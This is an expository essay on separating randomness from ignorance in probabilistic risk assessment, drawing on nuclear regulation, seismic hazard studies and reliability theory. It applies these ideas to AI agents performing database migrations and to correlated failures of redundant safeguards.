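The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains its approach in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current revision of a report known as NUREG-1855. The guidance covers aleatory uncertainty only briefly, because the accident sequences of a PRA already represent it. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into three types and asks plant owners to treat each type differently.

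Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails. Owners can express it as distributions and run these through the whole PRA. They get the distributions by using Bayes' theorem to combine records or by asking experts. The amount of work depends on what the PRA is for. In the least demanding category, a single estimate for each number may be enough, with a range or a discussion of the uncertainty. In the middle category, owners need means and distributions for the events that contribute significantly to the risk, and in the most demanding category they need them for every event. When the rates of several components come from the same data, the computer has to use each value it draws for all of them.

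Model uncertainty arises when specialists have no agreed way to represent something. NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of MELCOR and MAAP, two computer programs that predict how a reactor core melts. Both match the available measurements well, but they make different assumptions about, for example, how far solid debris can block a flow path, and there is little data to settle which is right. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts could include several models and weight them, but typically choose one. The reactor's owner then has to test whether a credible alternative would bring the result up to or over the regulator's limit. If it would, the owner has to justify the application anyway. An owner can avoid most of this work by using a consensus model, meaning a peer-reviewed one that the relevant specialists have widely adopted.

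Completeness uncertainty is about what the PRA leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, such as when a plant's PRA does not model earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The owner can then extend the PRA, show that even the worst credible outcome would add negligible risk, or narrow the request. If the PRA does not cover fires, for example, the owner can propose a change that does not affect any equipment for dealing with them. These methods do not work for a danger that nobody has recognised. The NRC course mentions the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. Engineers at some plants had underestimated such corrosion because they made wrong assumptions about leaks. Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins, against unknown dangers, whereas Kaplan and Garrick would have estimated a frequency for them. The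 NRC's choice seems safer because a clean record reveals little about rare accidents.

NRC staff usually compare the mean with numerical acceptance guidelines to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 staff paper that recommended the mean partly because the Commission's safety goals already used it. According to that paper, the mean in a typical PRA is at about the 70th to 80th percentile, so it is a more cautious choice than the median. In the three-rate example, 75% of the weight is likewise on rates below the mean.

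The staff sort results into four groups: well below the guidelines, closer to them but not challenging them, challenging them, and clearly above them. They ask for more justification as the mean gets closer to the guidelines. Percentiles matter less than the mean. If the mean is in the second group but the 95th percentile is in the third, the staff still place the result in the second. They examine the whole distribution more closely once the mean itself challenges the guidelines.

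A mean above the limit does not automatically end an application, because the NRC also considers safety margins, layers of backup protection and monitoring plans. An owner might offer extra precautions, such as posting someone to watch for fires near a faulty barrier. Drouin and colleagues add that the precaution has to suit the accident. A fire watch may help with slow-growing fires, but not with an explosive electrical fault.

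### SSHAC and rival models of earthquakes

Earthquake analysts routinely put several rival models into one calculation and give each a weight, which reactor analysts seldom do. They arrange the models in a logic tree. Suppose there are two models of how shaking weakens with distance, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and two estimates of the largest earthquake a fault can produce, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The tree has four combinations, whose weights are the products 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12.

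Each combination produces one hazard curve, which shows how often per year the shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. To calculate a curve, analysts add up the contributions of earthquakes of every size and distance, and account for how differently similar earthquakes can shake the same site. This chance variation affects the shape of each curve. Ignorance about which models are right spreads the curves apart. The tree therefore serves as the outer loop, with combinations of models in place of randomly drawn rates.

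The weights come from expert judgment, and most of SSHAC's rules are about how to obtain it. The committee wanted the weights to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had studied the same site, not just the views of the experts consulted. Experts therefore have to evaluate all the credible models impartially, including their own, and somebody has to take responsibility for the final distribution and document the reasons for it. Independent reviewers check both the technical work and the process.

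SSHAC defined four levels of study so that effort could match the importance of the site and the amount of controversy. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and assigns the weights. At Level 2, the team also contacts the people who developed the models or hold the data. At Level 3, those people meet in workshops and challenge each other's models in front of the team. At Level 4, a facilitator leads a panel of experts who each make their own evaluation, and then combines the results.

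According to the NRC, many seismic studies adopted these rules in the 15 years after they appeared. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the practical guidance. The process lets people trace where a weight came from and dispute it. Checking whether the weight is accurate is much harder, because strong earthquakes are too rare at any one site.

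### Expected dose at Yucca Mountain

The US government once planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Its rules required an estimate of the expected radiation dose to a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", a hypothetical person representing the more heavily exposed people near the site. Helton and Sallaberry (2007) found in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Expected Dose* that the rules were not entirely clear about what "expected" meant mathematically. An expected value is an average, and here there were two kinds of uncertainty to average over, randomness and ignorance.

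One was chance. Nobody could predict when an earthquake or volcanic eruption might disturb the waste, or how severe it would be. The other was ignorance about quantities that the analysis assumed to be fixed but that scientists knew only roughly. Helton and Sallaberry averaged over each in turn:

expected dose at time *τ* = E_E{ E_A[ *D*(*τ* | *a*, *e*) ] }

In this simplified form of their expression, *D* is the dose, *a* stands for the future events and *e* for the poorly known quantities. The inner average, E_A, is over all possible future events with *e* held fixed, and the outer average, E_E, is over the possible values of *e*. Stopping after the inner average gives one expected-dose curve for each set of values of *e*, and the spread of the curves shows how much of the uncertainty in the expected dose comes from ignorance. Helton and Sallaberry plotted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles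 of such curves along with the overall mean.

One quicker way to calculate the same mean is to sample the poorly known quantities together with the time and severity of a disturbance, and then weight the resulting doses. The average is correct, but each curve now shows the weighted dose from one simulated disturbance rather than the expected dose for one set of values, so the spread of the curves reflects both chance and ignorance. The two kinds of plot look alike, and Helton and Sallaberry report that people who missed the difference misread results and sometimes made outright errors. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by plotting the results of many test runs without saying what stayed fixed from one run to the next.

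### Probability boxes

All of these methods require somebody to assign weights to the possible rates. Some analysts object that they often know only the upper and lower limits of a rate, so any weights would be invented. They can instead use a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that encloses every probability distribution they consider possible.

Suppose the analysts of the reactor accident know only that its rate is constant and lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the accident happens within *t* years, then:

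1 − e^(−0.00001*t*) ≤ *F*(*t*) ≤ 1 − e^(−0.001*t*)

After 100 years, the probability that the accident has occurred is between 0.1% and 9.5%. Both curves rise over time because the accident occurs at random, and the gap between them reflects ignorance about the rate. If the analysts learned the exact rate, the two curves would merge into one ordinary distribution. For more complicated systems, Kamariotis, Antinori and colleagues (2019) describe a nested method in which the outer loop searches through intervals without weights, while the inner loop draws chance events from distributions.

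Scott Ferson, a risk analyst, defends this approach in an email exchange that appears in *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020). He objects to treating every value in a range as equally likely, and to treating two unknown quantities as independent just because nobody knows how they are related. For example, if two costs each lie between $0 and $1 million, their total lies between $0 and $2 million. Assuming equal likelihood and independence gives a 98% chance that the total is below $1.8 million, although nobody had any evidence for that. With the p-box, the total could still be anywhere in that range.

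Ullrika Sahlin, another participant in the exchange, prefers to express ignorance as subjective probability, and to make that probability imprecise when assessors have doubts about it. She would let assessors choose any method they can justify, which Ferson called "a bit anarchic". Ferson compared separating the two kinds of uncertainty to "dividing ice from snow", and conceded that it is hard to do in fine detail.

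A p-box makes decisions harder. In the three-rate example, where the safety limit is 0.0002, the analysts can report only that the true rate is between a twentieth of the limit and five times the limit. They have no mean to compare with the limit, so a regulator like the NRC would need either more data or a different rule.

### When the bounds depend on the loop

Nested simulation can also mislead people who do use weights. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that the bounds from such a simulation may not express confidence in a probability. Jyrkama and Pandey made the same objection a year earlier, using the example of a pipe that cracks and then leaks.

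In their model, the time until the leak is *T* + *W*/*R*, where *T* is the time until a crack starts, *W* is the thickness of the pipe wall (40 mm) and *R* is the speed at which the crack grows. Cracks start after roughly 36 years on average, with a wide spread, and then take about eight months to grow through the wall. Both *T* and *R* vary at random, and the analyst knows their distributions exactly.

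The apparent uncertainty depends on how the analyst assigns *T* and *R* to the loops. At 400 months, the probability of a leak is about 42%. If the outer loop draws the growth speed, almost every pass gives a figure close to that, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 41% and 42%. If the outer loop draws the date on which the crack starts, nearly every pass gives either 0% or 100%, because the leak follows the crack so quickly, and the percentiles are about 0% and 100%. The mean is 42% either way, but the analyst would seem almost certain of it in the first case and to know nothing in the second.

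Jyrkama and Pandey call these "sensitivity bounds". They show how strongly the result depends on whatever is in the outer loop, which is useful, but they don't show how far the 42% might be wrong. The probability in this model is a fixed number, uncertain only because the simulation has a limited length. Real confidence bounds require uncertainty about the distributions themselves, such as when the analyst has estimated the spread of the crack dates from a small sample of pipes. Nested simulation then works as intended, with the uncertain spread in the outer loop and the individual crack dates in the inner loop.

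The objection is sound, but it applies to careless sorting rather than to nested simulation itself. Kaplan and Garrick defined a frequency by imagining repeated trials, so an analyst has to specify what is repeated. If it is a whole population of pipes, crack dates vary from one pipe to the next and belong in the inner loop. Whether one particular old pipe has already cracked is a fact that an inspection could reveal, much like the missing backup, so it may belong in the outer loop.

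Arbitrary sorting is a practical danger because some software lets users label a variable as either randomness or ignorance. Jyrkama and Pandey mention xLPR, a US project on ruptures in nuclear piping, in which many variables can go in either loop. PNNL, a US government laboratory, used a two-loop simulation of cracking in welds to test how much the choice matters. It concluded that the insights from such studies are generally unlikely to hold if the labels change.

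Engineers had not settled on one practice by 2026. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* reports that the theory is well understood but that engineering calculations often still mix the two kinds of uncertainty, openly or tacitly. It recommends choosing a method to suit the available information and the purpose of the analysis. The options include p-boxes, distributions over rates, and fuzzy probabilities, which use degrees of possibility instead of weights. It also advises engineers to identify the quantities that most affect the failure probability and collect data on those first. For the leaking pipe, that would mean studying when cracks start, since better measurements of how fast they grow would barely change the estimate.

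## The argument that only the average risk should guide a decision

Reactor and earthquake analysts work hard to keep randomness and ignorance apart. The staff of the US nuclear regulator then base most of their decisions on the mean, which comes out the same however the analysts divided the uncertainty. An argument with four premises supports them:

1. An agent's probabilities for the possible failure rates combine with the rates themselves into one average probability of failure.
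2. The agent makes the decision once, about a single action.
3. Nobody will learn anything relevant before the consequences arrive.
4. Only expected results matter, meaning the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.

If all four are true, two actions with the same possible results and the same average risk are equally worth taking, and the split between randomness and ignorance is irrelevant.

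A little algebra shows why. Suppose a successful migration is worth *G* and a failed one costs *L*. At a known failure rate *θ*, the expected result is (1 − *θ*)*G* − *θL*. An agent that doesn't know the rate averages this over its distribution over rates:

E[(1 − *θ*)*G* − *θL*] = (1 − *m*)*G* − *mL*

Here *m* is the average risk. The expected result falls in a straight line as the rate *θ* rises, so the possibility of a worse rate exactly offsets the possibility of a better one, and the spread of the rates has no effect.

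Suppose success is worth $3,000 and failure costs $100,000. On the bad network, the expected result is 0.99 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,970. In the driver version, the migration is worth $2,485 on average with the newer driver and −$2,665 with the older one. Weighted at 90% and 10%, these average $1,970. The unchecked backup has the same expected result. An agent that knew it had the older driver would not run the migration, but under the third premise, it cannot learn this in time.

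An agent can accept this argument and still be cautious about large losses. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt the company, the agent can give that loss much more weight than its dollar value. This makes the migration less attractive, but by the same amount in all three versions.

### The hidden coin

A coin bet from the National Academies panel's review of SSHAC illustrates the argument. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $21 if a fair coin lands heads. Its average payout is $10.50, whether the uncertainty is aleatory (before the toss) or epistemic (after the toss, while a hand still covers the coin).

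A person who valued the two situations differently could lose money for no reason. If they were willing to buy the ticket for $10.20 before the toss and sell it for $9.80 afterward, while the coin was still covered, they could end up 40 cents poorer without having learned anything.

The example assumes that nobody has looked at the coin. If the seller might have peeked, the offer itself is evidence of tails, and the buyer should lower the probability of heads. The ticket is still worth its average payout, calculated with that lower probability.

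### One hazard, two sets of percentiles

SSHAC told analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty throughout a study and to show users the epistemic part in full. The panel agreed that this is very useful while experts are comparing models, because they need to know how far to trust each one. It thought a few rough tests of how much each input matters might be enough for planning where to collect more data. It objected mainly to using the full display for the final decision, such as how strong to make a building.

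The objection rests on the choice, described earlier, between treating earthquakes as random over a region and attributing them to faults in unknown places. In a simplified regional model, damaging shaking occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 years. In a simplified fault model, there is a 20% chance that an undiscovered fault near the site produces such shaking on average once in 200 years, and an 80% chance that there is no fault and no such shaking.

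| Frequency of damaging shaking | Regional model | Fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Median | Once in 1,000 years | Never |
| 84th percentile | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years |

If the limit is once in 500 years, a regulator who uses the 84th percentile will approve the site under the regional model and reject it under the fault model. If the limit is once in 2,000 years, a regulator who uses the median will reject the site under the regional model and approve it under the fault model. A regulator who uses the mean will make the same decision under either model. The panel therefore concluded that any decision based on percentiles, including the median, depends on an "essentially arbitrary" choice of how much epistemic uncertainty to put into the models.

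The same thing can happen with the migration. The 95th percentile of the failure rate for the unchecked backup was 0%, but an evaluator who counts missing backups as random failures that affect 1% of databases would put that percentile at 1%. The mean is 1% in both cases.

In *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, Liou and Abrahamson (2024) try to make the split less arbitrary. They attribute aleatory variability mainly to physical behaviour that a model leaves out, and epistemic uncertainty to doubt about whether the model correctly represents what it includes. The model's simplicity then determines the labels. But someone still has to decide how simple to make the model, so the panel's objection to percentiles still applies.

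Liou and Abrahamson even give it some support. Their 2024 conference abstract, *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, reports that the true hazard will generally not lie within the epistemic range of highly simplified models. The regional model above is an extreme example because it puts all its weight on a frequency of once in 1,000 years. If earthquakes come from a fault that may or may not be there, the true frequency is either once in 200 years or zero.

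### Relabelling the uncertainties in a reactor weld

The PNNL study of cracking welds, mentioned earlier, tested the effect of relabelling on a realistic engineering model. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) simulated a weld in a nuclear reactor's pipework and calculated the pressure at which it would burst after 60 years. Their uncertain inputs included the metal's strength, the speed of crack growth and the residual stress left in the metal by welding.

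They ran seven versions in which each input kept the same probability distribution and only the labels changed. One version treated all the main inputs as random, another treated them all as unknown, and the rest were mixtures. Each version ran 3,000 passes of the outer loop, which represented ignorance, and simulated 3,000 welds per pass, producing nine million burst pressures.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled the nine million results, the curves for the seven versions were indistinguishable. In each version, about 17% of the simulated welds had a crack right through the wall and a burst pressure of zero. They acknowledge that this agreement might seem trivial, because pooling ignores the labels. The agreement mainly confirms that the simulation was large enough and that the average risk does not depend on the classification.

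The results differed widely when the researchers kept the two loops apart. They calculated the mean burst pressure in each outer pass, then found the value that this mean would exceed with 95% probability. That value varied by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's normal operating pressure. Much of the difference depended on whether they had labelled the residual stress as random or unknown. The means vary more if the stress is unknown, because each pass then uses a single stress instead of thousands of different ones that largely average out.

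An engineer could therefore make the weld look much safer or more dangerous by relabeling an input, without any new information. Unwin and colleagues concluded that anyone who believes the two kinds of uncertainty are really distinct needs a more consistent and defensible way to classify inputs. Until one exists, the pooled result is the safer basis for a decision about the weld, because it does not depend on how the inputs are labeled.

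### Mean, median or percentile?

Many engineers still prefer percentiles. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer defended them when engineers debated the issue in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* in 2005. *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) quotes their view that engineers should choose the percentile that "reflects the desired degree of confidence" that a design is as safe as intended.

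*Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022) describes this as two choices. Engineers might first decide that a power plant must withstand shaking so strong that it occurs only once in 10,000 years on average. Their models disagree about how strong that shaking is, so they must also decide how confident they want to be that the design covers it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects designs to use the 84th percentile, the strength of shaking that analysts are 84% confident will be exceeded no more than once in 10,000 years on average.

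For a regulator with such a rule, the labels affect safety. Bommer accepts that the labels make no difference to the mean, as long as analysts include every uncertainty and count none twice. But analysts who treat ignorance as randomness will probably underestimate the 84th percentile. In the two-model case, that mistake would lower the 84th percentile from once in 200 years to once in 1,000.

In the same volume of the journal, McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that if a decision has to use a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable. They wrote that the mean agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with earlier safety goals and cost-benefit analyses. A cost-benefit analysis needs the expected loss, which for a single decision depends only on the mean frequency, so neither the median nor the 84th percentile can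 replace the mean.

The mean does not have to be a candidate for the true rate, though people sometimes object that it may be a rate nobody believes. In the fault model, damaging shaking occurs either once in 200 years or never, so nobody who accepts the model thinks the true rate is the mean of once in 1,000 years. Similarly, the average roll of a die is 3.5, which is impossible to roll but is still the right number for working out what a bet on the total is worth.

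SSHAC noted that analysts sometimes preferred the median because it is stable. One expert with an extreme opinion can raise the mean a great deal but barely move the median. The panel replied that SSHAC had given no clear rationale for basing decisions on the median. The median is stable largely because it does not depend on how bad the worst rates are, and in the three-rate reactor example the worst rate contributed about 83% of the average risk. If an extreme opinion deserves little weight, analysts can openly give it little weight and still use the mean.

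Zanetti and colleagues argue that the choice depends on practical aims as well as knowledge. Officials might reasonably ignore the most alarming models for a storage building in a quiet region if its collapse would kill nobody. For a power plant, they might use the highest frequency that any model gives. A supporter of the mean can answer that the size of the loss already accounts for the stakes. A reactor accident does far more harm than the collapse of a storage building, so the same probability justifies much more spending on safety. Raising the probability as well would count the stakes twice.

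This answer works if the weights on the models are unbiased. Zanetti and colleagues mention that scientists may lean toward less alarming forecasts, which would make the mean too low. The direct remedy is to correct the weights, but a regulator who suspects a bias and cannot measure it may find a high percentile easier to defend and enforce.

People who agree to use the mean must still choose what to average. Suppose two equally plausible models give 0.2 g and 0.6 g as the strength of shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and in both models shaking twice as strong is four times as rare. The average of the two strengths is 0.4 g. But if analysts average the frequencies at each strength, the shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years is about 0.45 g. Bommer notes that there is a case for averaging the strengths when designing a structure, although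 standard practice is to average the frequencies. The four-premise argument supports averaging the frequencies, because expected results depend on how probable each strength of shaking is.

According to Liou and Abrahamson, building codes typically specify the mean for design, but engineers can also check how the finished structure would perform if a higher percentile turned out to be correct. If it would suffer serious damage, the owner can prepare an emergency plan.

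### When the average may change

The panel did not think that a decision should always rest on the present mean alone. It cited a 1995 study by the engineer Daniele Veneziano, who argued that the present mean is all that matters if the mean hazard will stay the same throughout a project's life, but that if new information may change the mean, the decision should also depend on how it might change.

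The panel's example was retrofitting, or strengthening a finished structure. Suppose a planned building's estimated risk is just below the legal limit. Strengthening it costs $0.5 million now or $2 million after it is built. If there is a 30% chance that new research will push the estimate over the limit, waiting costs $0.6 million on average, so the owner should strengthen it now. If no new research were expected, the same building would not need the extra strength, even though its average risk is the same.

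A careful analyst expects future rises and falls in the estimate to balance, because otherwise the present estimate would already be wrong. But a rise may force an expensive retrofit, while a fall brings little benefit to an owner who has already paid for the steel. The argument assumed that the owner's costs follow a straight line as the estimate changes, but they jump when the estimate crosses the legal limit.

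In *Seismic Design Under Time-Varying Epistemic Uncertainty and Safety Constraints*, Veneziano, Agarwal and Karaca worked out the effect for buildings in Los Angeles. They compared eight designs for a nine-storey steel building and nine for a two-storey concrete one, numbered from weakest to strongest, with Design 1 just meeting the regulations. They assumed that earthquakes and independent studies would each prompt a change in the estimated hazard about once in 20 years, and that regulators would sometimes tighten the rules. An owner whose building no longer complied had to pay 15% of the original construction cost for access to the structure, plus twice what the added protection would have cost at the start.

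| What may change during the building's life | Best nine-storey design | Best two-storey design |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated hazard and safety rules | 7 | 6 |
| Estimated hazard only | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 to 7, about equally good | 1 |

The two-storey building shows the effect most clearly. If nobody will ever revise the hazard or the rules, the owner should build to the legal minimum. The possibility of a revised hazard estimate alone makes design 4 the best choice, although it costs about 8% more to build. The nine-storey building benefits from extra strength even without revisions because it is more prone to damage. Veneziano and colleagues chose some of their inputs by judgment, so their figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

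They also found that waiting can be worthwhile. If the owner of the two-storey building plans to upgrade to design 7 rather than the legal minimum whenever a retrofit becomes necessary, the best initial design drops from 6 to 4. The owner spends less at first and pays for design 7 only if new information or rules require a retrofit.

Veneziano, Agarwal and Karaca (2009) conclude in *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* that the best decision depends only on the total uncertainty and on how that total may vary during the project. If no survey will find a hidden fault while the building stands, the owner should treat uncertainty about it exactly like the randomness of earthquakes. The labels themselves are therefore unimportant, even with Veneziano's exception, because an analyst can't tell from the word "epistemic" how much people may learn in time to affect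 the project.

Forecasting how an estimate will change is difficult, and the panel did not recommend attempting it even for critical facilities. It suggested instead calculating a separate mean hazard from each expert's opinions. The spread of these means roughly indicates where the overall estimate might move, and the choice between regional and fault models hardly affects the spread because each value is a mean. The panel admitted that this method is an imperfect substitute, since it assumes that new evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

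The panel also expected this approach to save work, because calculations with a single best-estimate model often come close to the mean. This shortcut can understate the mean when the worst rates are much higher than the best estimate. In the three-rate reactor example, the mean was about three times the best estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year.

An evaluator can face the same asymmetry as a building's owner. If an agent's estimated risk is just below the approval limit, incidents after release may raise the estimate above it, and companies that built their systems around the agent may then have to replace it at great expense.

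### Which premise each objection denies

Anyone who wants the split between randomness and ignorance to affect a decision has to reject at least one of the four premises. Supporters of probability boxes deny that the possible rates always combine into one average, because they think analysts often have no basis for weighting them. The premise of a single decision about a single action fails when an agent runs thousands of migrations that all depend on the same unchecked belief about backups. Veneziano's exception applies when people will learn something relevant before all the consequences arrive, as an agent can by looking for the backup before it runs the script. Regulators who insist on a high percentile usually deny that only expected results matter, as do people who would pay to avoid unknown odds even when the average probability is the same.

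## Why failures from shared ignorance come together

The argument for using only the average risk was about a single action. But an agent may run the same kind of migration for a hundred customers, and its developer may run a hundred copies of the agent at once. If the average risk is 1% per migration, one in a hundred will fail on average, whether the failures come one at a time or all together.

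### Three agents and a hundred migrations

Suppose three agents each run 100 migrations, with an average risk of 1% per migration.

The first agent works over the bad network, where each connection drops independently. The chance that all 100 migrations succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The second agent uses the same migration tool for every customer and is 99% sure that the tool copies the old tables before emptying them. If the agent is wrong, all 100 customers lose their data, and otherwise none do. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1%.

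The third agent uses a new tool that ruins a fixed share of databases, but nobody knows what the share is. Low rates are more plausible than high ones. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the rates between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%, with half its probability on rates below 0.7% and a twentieth on rates above 3%. With this distribution, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%.

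| Result of 100 migrations | Independent failures | Unknown rate, Beta(1, 99) | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 63% | 50% | 1% |
| Five or more failures | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| All 100 fail | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each ruined database costs $100,000 and the losses add up, the expected loss is $100,000 for all three agents. Someone who accepts the argument for the average risk can then ignore the difference between the agents, even over a hundred actions. The difference matters when losses don't add up. If every failure would leak the same password, the first leak does all the harm, so the agent with the shared flaw is by far the safest. If the hundred databases are copies of each other, the company loses its data only when all of them fail, so the same agent is by far the most dangerous.

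Running many copies of an agent at once can also do more damage than having one agent repeat an action. If the second agent works through the customers one by one and somebody stops it after the first loss, the flaw ruins one database, whereas a hundred copies acting at once would ruin a hundred. On the bad network, a first failure gives no reason to stop, because the risk stays at 1%.

### The formula and the inequality

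The Beta(1, *b*) distribution gives a failure rate *θ* the density *b*(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹. At a known rate, the chance that *n* actions all succeed is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. Averaging this over the distribution gives:

E[(1 − *θ*)ⁿ] = ∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)ⁿ *b*(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹ d*θ* = *b* ∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ d*θ* = *b*/(*b* + *n*)

For the third agent, *b* is 99 and *n* is 100, so the chance of a clean record is 99/199, or 49.7%.

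Working through the migrations one at a time gives the same number. The first succeeds with probability 99/100. That success makes low failure rates slightly more plausible, so the second succeeds with probability 100/101, the third with probability 101/102, and the hundredth with probability 198/199. The product of these fractions is 99/199. Over the hundred successes, the risk that the next migration fails roughly halves.

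Uncertainty about the failure rate can raise the chance of 100 successes. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The chance of 100 successes is 100% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one, which averages 57%. At a known rate of 1%, it is 37%. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0% adds 63 percentage points, while raising it to 2% removes only 23, because the chance has already fallen most of the way to zero at 1%.

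Mathematicians call the general rule Jensen's inequality. If *m* is the average risk, then:

E[(1 − *θ*)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − *m*)ⁿ and E[*θ*ⁿ] ≥ *m*ⁿ

Uncertainty about a shared rate makes it more likely that nothing fails (the left-hand inequality) and also more likely that everything fails (the right-hand one). For a single action, *n* is 1 and the two sides of each inequality are equal, which is why the source of the uncertainty made no difference to the expected result of one migration.

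### Two safeguards that must both fail

Suppose a company has two agents review each script, one after the other, before it runs. Each agent misses 1% of dangerous scripts, and a dangerous script runs only if both miss it.

If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they share an unknown failure rate with the Beta(1, 99) distribution, the chance is the average of the squared rate, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

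E[*θ*²] = *m*² + Var(*θ*) = 0.0001 + 0.000098 ≈ 0.0002

That is about 2 in 10,000. If a single flaw with a 1% probability disables both, the chance is 1 in 100, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

| Two safeguards | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Unknown shared rate | 1.98% | 0.02% |
| Shared flaw | 1% | 1% |

The two figures in each row add up to 2%, which is the average number of failures. With more safeguards, the chances of at least one failure, at least two, and so on up to all of them still add up to the average number of failures. So if each safeguard keeps the same average risk, sharing can only move probability between these outcomes. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) finds a similar redistribution across systems that need at least *k* of their *n* parts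 to work. At one extreme is a series system, which fails if any part fails. Positive dependence between the parts makes such a system less likely to fail, according to TU Delft's online textbook *System Reliability*. At the other extreme is a system like the two safeguards, which fails only if every part does.

Even when safeguards share only a small part of their risk, that part can account for most of the chance that they all fail together. Suppose two safeguards each have a 1% risk of failing, with a tenth of that risk coming from a common flaw and the rest independent. The chance that both fail is then about 11 in 10,000, and the common flaw accounts for 10 of those 11.

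### What the actions have in common

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen thought the distinction between randomness and ignorance mattered more for revealing dependence than for showing which uncertainties can be reduced. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and analysts may miss this dependence if they model the uncertainty wrongly. Their two examples covered systems with several parts and reliability over time. The two safeguards are a simple system with several parts, and an agent that repeats a migration has to stay reliable over time.

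Ignorance does not always make failures come together. Suppose a hundred customers each have their own technical staff and a separate 1% chance of having no backup. An agent that doesn't check for backups is ignorant about every customer, but the failures are independent, so the chance of at least one is again 63%.

Chance events can also make failures happen together. A storm that cuts the power to a data centre interrupts every migration running there. *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description* (2011) covers both shared chance and shared ignorance under the term "Bayes-dependence", which means that parts of a system are independent once certain shared factors are fixed, but depend on each other when those factors are uncertain. Its examples include temperature, rain and a central unit that affects the units around it. The mathematics is the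 same whether the shared factor is a future storm or an existing fault that nobody has found.

To judge whether failures will come together, an evaluator has to ask which unknown facts the actions have in common, because epistemic uncertainty isn't always shared. Uncertainty about the agent itself almost certainly is. For example, nobody may know whether an agent misunderstands a common migration tool, but the answer is the same for every copy of that agent.

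### State-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear analysts face this problem when an accident requires two similar pumps to fail. They rarely have enough records on each pump, so they estimate both failure rates from the same data on pumps like them. If those data make one pump look too reliable, they make the other look too reliable as well. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, calls this state-of-knowledge correlation in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008).

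The correlation comes from the analysts' uncertainty about the pumps' shared failure rate, not from one pump affecting the other. If they learned the exact rate, the remaining failures would be independent. By contrast, a flood could disable both pumps however well the analysts know them.

Analysts who multiply the two average failure probabilities get *m*² when they should have E[*θ*²], so their estimate is too low. The error grows with their uncertainty about the rate. They often describe the rate with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and measure its width by a range factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The correct average probability that both pumps fail is about 1.6 times *m*² at a range factor of 3 and about 7 times *m*² at a range factor of 10.

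Many accident sequences don't involve similar components, so the effect on a whole plant is smaller. EPRI calculated what share of the total risk must come from sequences with shared failure rates for the correlation to change the total by 10%.

| Range factor | Share of total risk if two similar components must fail | Share if three must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 18% | About 3% |
| 5 | About 8% | About 1% |
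| 10 | About 2% | Much less than 1% |

The risk estimate for a plant with triple backups and poor data can therefore be too low even if such accidents seem to contribute almost nothing. The effect shrinks as the plant collects separate data for pumps that do different jobs. According to EPRI, the middle category of the US engineering standard for these assessments requires analysts to account for the correlation when it is significant, and the most demanding category requires them to run the uncertainty through the whole model. EPRI adds that some plants' models were built in a way that prevents software from doing this correctly.

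State-of-knowledge correlation limits what the cracking-weld study proved about labels. Unwin and colleagues got the same pooled result under seven sets of labels because they were estimating the strength of one weld at a time. With two pumps, an analyst who draws a separate rate for each gets a different average risk for the system than one who draws a single rate for both. Supporters of using the average risk can accept this and keep their argument, because the decision still rests on an average. But it has to be the average for the whole system, which nobody can calculate from the average risks of the parts alone.

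### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated tasks

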